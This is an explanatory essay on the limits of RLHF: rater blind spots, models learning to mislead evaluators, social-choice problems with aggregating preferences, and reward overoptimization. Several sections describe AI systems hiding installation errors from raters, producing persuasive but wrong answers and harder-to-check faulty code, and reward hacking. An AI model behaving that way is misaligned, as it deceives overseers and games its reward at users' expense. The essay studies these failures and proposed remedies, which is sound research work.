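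In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose for illustration that a failed installation is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the agent hides it, while skipping the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values the empty log at −0.6, which is higher than the −5 for a log that shows the error. Training therefore favors hiding errors. The log that shows the error would score higher only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

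Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**. The policy looks better than the best policy would because the rater overestimates it more. If the rater is too suspicious, the result can be a different failure, **overjustification**, in which the policy sacrifices real value to prove it did the work. An agent might fill the log with details that the rater doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues compare such an agent to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

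They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, any policy that RLHF favors over the truly best one must show at least one of these failures. The favored policy looks better to raters than the best policy but is actually worse, so raters must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy.

Raters can also make mistakes by overlooking value, even when nothing is hidden from them. Casper and colleagues imagine one action that is always worth 1 and another that raters score at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, because they overlook its value. Raters comparing the two prefer the first action 60% of the time, although the second scores 4 on average even with the oversights.

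Casper and colleagues called partial observability tractable because developers can show raters everything the model saw. Of their labels, this one has aged worst. Showing raters everything works for a robot hand, where a second camera is enough, but it works less well for an agent whose logs run to thousands of lines. Casper and colleagues themselves noted that limited time can leave raters effectively unable to see information that is available to them.

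### Work that raters cannot check

Giving raters more time doesn't always help them find errors. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which raters had unlimited time to check machine-written summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. Training a model on such raters' judgments could teach it to make errors that are harder to catch.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models either to answer questions about long stories, choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, or to write short programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people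 mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 questions per task, without saying whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Readers had three minutes and programmers ten, and both earned more for correct verdicts. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts a great deal:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
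|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chat reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Programmers put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's code, spending longer on it and writing more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stuck to one line of argument, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

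The story half of this experiment, however, has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the code cut the stories off so early that roughly 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could only learn to judge whether an answer sounded right.

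When Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward version with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the programming task.

Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They say they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because hurried raters can't check long documents, and that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. The first point is reasonable, and it makes the experiment a case of partial observability. But limits on raters don't explain why the model answering the questions also lacked the story, and the original paper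 had presented its setup as standard practice.

The programming result is the stronger of the two. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but it is still unknown how strongly models trained with ordinary RLHF act on it. Casper and colleagues still seem right to call this problem fundamental, though the best-known evidence for it is weaker than its many citations suggest.

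### Possible remedies

**AI-assisted critique** gives the rater a second model that points out flaws, or two models that argue for opposite answers. Earlier experiments found that debate between persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit when AI supplies the feedback. Wen and colleagues point out that most work on such aids has not tested them on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here. A critic can also be persuasive but wrong, so the rater needs a way to check its objections.

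Written rubrics replace one overall judgment with a list of specific questions. This should help raters who would otherwise forget to consider accuracy. But the crowdworkers in Hosking's study were already answering specific questions when an assertive tone misled them. They also marked more factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong prompt, although the mismatch doesn't affect whether the statements are true. A bad first impression seems to have affected their ratings on every question. Hosking and colleagues think precise instructions, examples and knowledgeable raters could reduce the effect but not remove it.

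**Verifiable rewards** replace the rater with an automatic check, which is the kind of departure that the label "fundamental" implies. They work where the check covers what matters. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. An automatic check that covers only part of the task leaves the rest open to the same problem. The two-test reward was also automatic, and training on it produced the misleading code.

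Even when every answer can be fully checked, training may not correct the model's stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward rules for small models on math problems with known answers. Models rewarded only for being correct became overconfident, while those rewarded using the Brier score were well calibrated. The Brier score is the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a lower score is better. A model that is right 70% of the time averages a penalty of 0.30 per answer if it always claims certainty and 0.21 if it states 70% confidence, so it earns more reward by reporting its confidence accurately.

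**Modeling the rater's beliefs** lets developers keep the human feedback but reinterpret it. If they knew that a rater praised the robot hand because it seemed to be holding the object, they could reward grasping instead of hovering. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. In three of four test cases, the correction led to the best policy where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can never learn from comparisons how differently the rater values the two.

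Real raters' beliefs are much harder to write down. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model a rater's beliefs about a few broad features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, instead of beliefs about whole sequences of events. They show that developers don't need the rater's exact features, as long as the developers' model can represent everything the rater's model can. They suggest building the developers' model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the work is theoretical and they have not tested the idea on human feedback.

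## Disagreement among raters and the single reward score

Raters who see everything and check it carefully may still pick different answers because they want different things. One person likes a blunt reply and another a gentle one, and neither has made a mistake. More comparisons will average out a rater's occasional errors, but they won't resolve this disagreement.

One person's choices can also be inconsistent. Someone may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A, perhaps because she judged the first two pairs on accuracy and the last on tone. Such choices are **intransitive**, so no ranking can match all of them.

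A reward model's scores don't show why raters' choices conflict. Suppose raters pick A over B 60% of the time. Every rater may lean slightly toward A and waver, or 60% may firmly want A while 40% firmly want B. The fitted reward gap between A and B is 0.41 in both cases. To separate the causes, developers would have to ask one person the same question twice, ask several people the same question, and ask one person about linked pairs. They usually pool the labels anonymously instead.

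In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term **hidden context** for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, random lapses and differences in the instructions that raters follow. They prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's value, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to raters. Disagreement about what matters rarely meets this condition.

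### A cycle among consistent raters

Suppose three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a loop, which researchers call a Condorcet cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

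To match a two-thirds majority, the Bradley-Terry model needs a gap of ln 2, or 0.69. Here it would need three such gaps:

$$r(A)-r(B)=r(B)-r(C)=r(C)-r(A)=0.69$$

This is impossible, because the three differences always add up to zero. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same reward. The model then predicts an even split on each pair, although the real split is 67–33. Three people with firm, conflicting views therefore produce the same rewards as three people with no preference. A single rater whose choices formed a cycle would also produce this tie.

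Equal rewards should leave the base model's proportions unchanged, but small training errors break the tie. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colors that followed this cyclic pattern. After RLHF, the model named green every time, though the simulated raters liked all three colors equally overall.

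*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the fitted rewards also depend on which pairs raters see. If nobody compares A with C, fitting the other two pairs gives A a reward 1.39 higher than C's. The reward model then predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when two-thirds prefer C.

Cycles may be common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that rankings are random, or depart from randomness only in structured ways, whereas real raters agree that most gibberish is worse than most sensible replies. A single cycle among thousands of answers may involve only answers that nobody wants.

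### Why the majority's favorite can lose

A single score can override a majority even when the majority's preferences form no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters rank A-B-C and 40% rank B-C-A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but the reward model puts B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks answers by their **Borda count**, the average rate at which an answer beats the others. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, changing any one score slightly no longer reduces the loss, and this happens only when each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins:

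$$\sum_{z}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z}P(y\succ z)$$

Here z runs over the other answers. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score. For the 60–40 example, the best fit is as follows:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
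|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B's reward score is 0.31 higher than A's, which implies that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. With β = 0.05 and a base model that gives all three answers equally often, the trained policy would give B more than 99% of the time.

B is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring broadly accepted answers over those with narrower but stronger support, and they note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

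The influence of C, an answer that nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C, A wins by 60% to 40%. If A and B are equally common among the sampled answers, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sample. The candidates usually come from a language model, so how often that model produces each answer can determine which one the raters appear to want. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on the same 60–40 pattern, with blue, red and green as A, B and C. RLHF produced red almost every time when the data included all three colors, and blue when they removed green.

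Near-duplicates have a similar effect, because ten paraphrases of C count as ten rivals. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that have many others similar to them. Someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

Another remedy is to take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the rewards, which many developers already do. This changes the rule from Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat. In the example, A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. But the vote treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous one.

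Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Suppose information about grants for low-income students is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. It is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but 80% of raters would pick an answer without it, so training would teach the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if raters always pick the answer they value more, no method can reliably recover average values from comparisons alone.

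### What Arrow's theorem implies for RLHF

Perhaps a better rule would avoid these problems altogether. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy five modest conditions at once. Reward fitting meets four of them in the ideal case:

| Arrow's condition | What it requires | Does reward fitting meet it? |
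|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for any individual rankings | Yes |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, never a cycle | Yes, because numbers always form a ranking |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too | Yes, if the model can give every answer any score |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's preferences always win | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B | No |

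The 60–40 example also shows that Borda count fails independence. Suppose the 60% group changes its ranking from A-B-C to A-C-B. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but B's Borda count falls from 70% to 40% and A moves into first place. Raters who favor A therefore have a reason to lie by ranking C above B, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that such incentives make RLHF vulnerable. Paid contractors have little to gain from this, but a group of users who rate responses with thumbs buttons and want to promote a cause might.

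Mishra, in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule would let developers train a model by RLHF while respecting democratic norms. This is less damaging than it sounds, because every rule gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and independence is a reasonable one to give up. It requires the group's ranking of A and B to ignore how people rank the other options, but those rankings can hint at how strongly each person prefers A to B.

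Mishra also applies a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting more than one person decide their own private matters. A chatbot can avoid some of this conflict by answering each user differently, but people may still object to what it tells others.

RLHF also differs from the elections that Arrow's theorem describes. Arrow assumed a fixed list of options and complete rankings from everyone affected, whereas a reward model learns from a few raters' judgments of a few pairs of answers and must score answers nobody has seen. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), Dai and Fleisig analyze such differences and how they affect what voting theorems mean for RLHF.

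The need to score unseen answers can even break the unanimity condition. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that compute a weighted sum of an answer's features. They test two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets a higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's choices form a ranking that the model can express, the model produces that ranking.

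They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting can fail both, even with every rater's complete ranking.

Their construction is easier to follow with named features. Suppose 60% of raters like detail and like warmth three times as much, while 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Answer A has detail 2 and warmth 1, B has detail 1 and warmth 1, and C has 0 for both. The majority ranks A over B over C, and the minority ranks them in reverse. The best-fitting reward puts positive weight on detail and none on warmth.

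We now add a near copy of each answer. The copy of C has slightly less detail than C and is warmer by half that amount. Every rater prefers the copy to C, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it has less detail. The reward model scores the copy lower than C because only the lost detail affects the score. The unanimous vote barely affects the fit because the two answers are so similar.

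Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, as far as the model's features allow, and rejects any ranking that overrides a unanimous preference. To use it, developers must know or estimate the majority's choice on every pair. The researchers describe their results as theoretical and did not aim to outperform existing RLHF. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that the unanimity failure can also occur with richer reward models, but a proof of this kind doesn't estimate how often such failures occur.

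### How much average satisfaction can RLHF lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage from combining preferences in this way. In their analysis, each rater assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and picks between two answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities, σ(k × the difference in value). The parameter k measures how strongly a difference in value affects the rater's choice, and is unrelated to the KL weight β. At k = 5, a rater who values one answer 0.2 more than another picks the higher-valued one 73% of the time.

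**Distortion** is the highest average value that any policy could achieve, divided by the average value that the trained policy delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

At k = 5 this is about 2.5, even with unlimited raters. Suppose 1% of raters value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 99% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.004. The minority nearly always picks A and the majority picks it slightly less than half the time, so A wins exactly half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. A is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other answer, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

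Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the base model (a KL limit), RLHF's worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k². With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially. In the proof's example, there are three answers, and most comparisons involve a popular one that the base model almost never gives. The rewards for the other two mainly reflect how each fares against the popular answer. But the policy has to choose between those two, and it chooses the one with far lower average value.

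These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues chose the examples to be bad. They leave open how badly RLHF can do under a KL limit when the compared answers come from the base model, as they often do in practice. Their results also show that inconsistent raters can help, because wavering reveals some information about how strongly raters prefer one answer. If raters always picked the answer they valued more, Borda count's distortion could be infinite.

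### Who the raters are

Even a perfect voting rule would reflect only the people who vote. In the 60–40 example, A comes first only if more than two-thirds of raters rank A-B-C. If 60% of users have that ranking but 70% of the hired raters do, the trained model will rank A first, although the users' own rankings would put B first.

Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' opinions with those of human groups in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. The raters may have been much less one-sided, since a small β exaggerates the majority's preferences. The opinion may also have come from an earlier stage of training.

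*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 English-speaking people from many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. Participants described their backgrounds and then rated models' answers, often on controversial topics. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to its rater, so researchers can compare what different groups want instead of treating their differences as noise.

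Recruiting a wider range of people doesn't help much if they all choose between similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that people's preferences vary far more than the answers of many leading models, so the usual ways of collecting comparisons miss even major differences in values around the world, including those along familiar political lines. If both answers favor individual freedom over tradition, for instance, a traditionalist's choice reveals little about her values. The researchers developed a different way to sample candidate answers, which helped standard training methods learn varied preferences. They used it to build Community Alignment, a large multilingual dataset.

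### Alternatives to a single score

Researchers call attempts to serve people with different values, rather than one imaginary average person, **pluralistic alignment**. One approach, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but did not give the reward model labels showing which criterion each rater had used.

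The method detected that the data mixed two objectives. The answers explained 53% of the variation in estimated value on the mixed data, compared with 77% or 89% on data with only one objective, depending on which one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Scoring each answer by a value near the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell slightly, from 68% to 66%. These results cover only the reward models, because the researchers did not use them to train a chatbot.

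Developers can tell from a wide range that something is missing, but not whether the cause is noise, conflicting instructions or a real clash of values. Cautious scoring can also hurt minorities. With the numbers in the grant example, it would still leave out the grant information, because most users find it slightly annoying.

**Nash learning from human feedback** drops the single score. It trains a model of which answer raters would pick from each pair, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

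$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the three-way cycle, any fixed answer loses to some rival by two to one. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time ties with every rival, so it is the solution. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma with a method of this kind, and on the cycle the model named each color about a third of the time. On the 60–40 pattern, the model gave the majority's favorite whether or not the third color was present. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater, with or without a KL limit.

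However, always giving A means always giving 40% of people their last choice, regardless of how much they dislike it. Randomizing over a cycle may give the same user conflicting answers to the same question on different days. The experiments with Gemma also used single-word answers, which are far simpler than real replies.

The remaining approach gives different people different answers. If half of users value only answer A and the other half only answer B, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, while a policy that knows who is asking can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as young people and city dwellers. The method learns one policy that comes close to the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once. In a test on people's ratings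 of four coffees, average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

Developers must choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, in training and when the model is in use. Small groups get weaker guarantees because they supply fewer comparisons. Other methods adapt to individuals. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one that learns a few shared reward functions and gives each rater a personal mixture of them. The method requires labels tied to identifiable raters, which most developers don't keep and some users may not want to provide.

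Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Personalization suits matters of taste better than matters of fact. A chatbot can reasonably use a different tone with supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage, but if it gives them different estimates of job losses, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

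## Optimizing a learned reward too far

Even if all raters agreed and never made a mistake, a reward model would still score some answers wrongly, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons and must score answers that nobody compared. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, some of which score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

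Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly but gives the top score to the remaining one, which is nonsense. Best-of-10 selection returns nonsense 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 returns it more than 99% of the time.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines **overoptimization** as a regime in which raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true one. By this definition, a policy whose true reward is still rising, but by less than its learned reward, is not yet overoptimized.

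Overoptimization can happen even with perfect raters, and more data reduces it. Biased ratings are a different problem, because they make the reward wrong on average however much data there is. Hard optimization also amplifies small biases in the ratings, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user.

Loopholes in a hand-written reward are a third problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites an agent that earned a high score in a racing game without completing the course. The reward was computed exactly as its programmers had written it, so the fix was to write a better rule. Researchers often use "reward hacking" for all three problems.

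### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated one reward model's scores as the true quality. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always picking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels.

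The researchers then optimized a language model against each small reward model. As optimization continued, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The labels always matched the gold scores, so rater error could not explain the fall.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. These formulas fit the gold score R, measured as a gain over the initial policy:

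$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(g-h\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(g-h\ln d)$$

Here g is the early gain and h is the harm that builds up later (α and β in Gao and colleagues' notation). Both values depend on the optimization method and the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, g − 2hd, is zero. This happens at d = g/2h, where the gain is g²/4h. The KL divergence for best-of-N is ln N − (N−1)/N, so we can also work out how many candidates this takes. With the illustrative values g = 1 and h = 0.2:

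| Candidates (N) | KL divergence | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 (peak) | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

A million candidates give a result barely better than 16 do.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(g/h − 1). With g = 1 and h = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20, then falls to 1.40 by a KL divergence of 60. The curve's formula can't be exact near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

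Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and fell at much higher KL divergences with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N. The same KL divergence can therefore represent very different amounts of optimization. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. In its tests, best-of-N came close to that limit, while PPO and DPO fell well short.

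DPO has no separate reward model, but it can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality with GPT-4's judgments and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

### Why quality falls

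Random error alone would not make true quality fall. Suppose the learned reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then truly better by 1 point on average. As the policy is optimized, its true quality keeps rising, but by half as much as its learned reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers that differ from those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

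Gao's team also shows which answers best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. With 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris highest. The tornado answer had a much higher learned score than the sponge answer and a much lower gold score.

Larger reward models reduced the harm from over-optimization. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies.

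Aouad and colleagues asked how far developers should optimize with a given amount of data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Raising K much beyond ln M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. Data also has steeply diminishing returns. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

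They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fit the peak gains closely, but a plain logarithm fit nearly as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root.

### When a KL penalty protects

The KL penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its probability before normalization by an extra factor of e^(1/β), so a weaker penalty (smaller β) magnifies the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from training on a faulty reward grows exponentially with both the size of the error and 1/β.

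In Gao's experiments, however, the penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Other work, including *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), reports that policies trained with a penalty do much better than those trained without one. These results are compatible if the runs without a penalty continued past the peak in gold score.

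A penalty can also fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues distinguish **light-tailed** errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, from **heavy-tailed** errors, whose probability falls more slowly. They prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

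To see why, take a policy that copies the base model except in a fraction 10/t of its answers, where it gives one with an error larger than t. This raises the average reward by at least 10. Suppose the base model produces such an answer with probability e^(−t) in the light-tailed case and 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case. The cost is then:

| Error threshold t | Share of answers changed | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
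|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.00015 | 4.6 |

When errors in the learned reward have a heavy tail, a model can reach the same average reward with less change from the base model by exploiting larger errors. Nearly all its answers are still those the base model would give, so users see almost no improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this **catastrophic Goodhart**, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

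The last column uses a different penalty, the Rényi divergence (here of order 2), which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting this divergence also limits how much reward a policy can gain from a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. The Rényi penalty behaved better than the KL penalty in their experiments, but they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially.

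Ordinary reward models probably don't have this problem. Kwa's team tested two open ones and found mostly light-tailed scores, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring text in 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But their search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and future rewards may be different. An agent that trades stocks for profit, for example, would have a heavy-tailed reward because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

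Light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are also unrelated to quality. In that case, a weaker penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that better answers always exist. But if a reward model is accurate about excellent and terrible answers and makes large errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores will go to overrated mediocre answers, even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Kwa and colleagues think a link between error and quality explains why Gao's gold scores fell.

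### Reward models that miss a change in the question

Some errors show up even without heavy optimization. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues tested whether reward models adjust their scores when a small change in the prompt calls for a different answer. One example pairs "What does RAM stand for in computing?" with the same question about ROM. "Random Access Memory" should score higher than "Read-Only Memory" for the first question and lower for the second.

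The researchers call such pairs **contrast instructions**. They built them automatically from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing, choosing prompts with similar wording but different preferred answers. One test fixes the prompt and swaps the answers, and the other fixes the answer and swaps the prompts. Guessing gives 50% on both:

| | Picks the right answer for a prompt | Picks the right prompt for an answer |
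|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| Reward model with both repairs | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The human figures come from three of the researchers voting on 100 examples, so they are only a rough benchmark. But the gap is large, and ordinary testing doesn't reveal it. The same reward models agreed with human rankings 75.6% of the time on the original datasets, where good and bad answers are often easy to tell apart.

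The first repair replaces some words in the training answers with synonyms. The second averages an answer's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Neither brought the models close to human performance.

For the chatbot experiment, the researchers instead trained a reward model directly on contrast instructions. They trained one chatbot with this model and another with a standard reward model, then asked people to judge the answers to 500 questions. Raters preferred the first chatbot's answer 42% of the time and the second's 31%, and were unsure about the rest. The share of acceptable answers was 52% for the first chatbot and 44% for the second. The first chatbot's answers were more useful, but their relevance and factual accuracy were barely different.

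About 92% of both chatbots' answers were relevant. This suggests that a reward model can match answers to questions poorly and still train a usable chatbot, because the base model already stays on topic. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so the near-chance scores may not apply to current reward models.

### Is a gold model a fair stand-in for people?

A gold model has faults of its own. In Gao's riddle example, best-of-30,000 selection chose an answer about a pothole, and the gold model scored it higher than "A sponge," though most people would disagree. The gold and small models were both built on GPT-3, so they may have made similar mistakes. If so, the experiment would understate how quickly a policy trained on human ratings goes wrong.

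Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out any gap between what raters pick and what people really want. This omission isolates the damage from imperfect learning. The decline in gold score shows that a learned reward can fail even when the labels perfectly match the standard used to judge the result.

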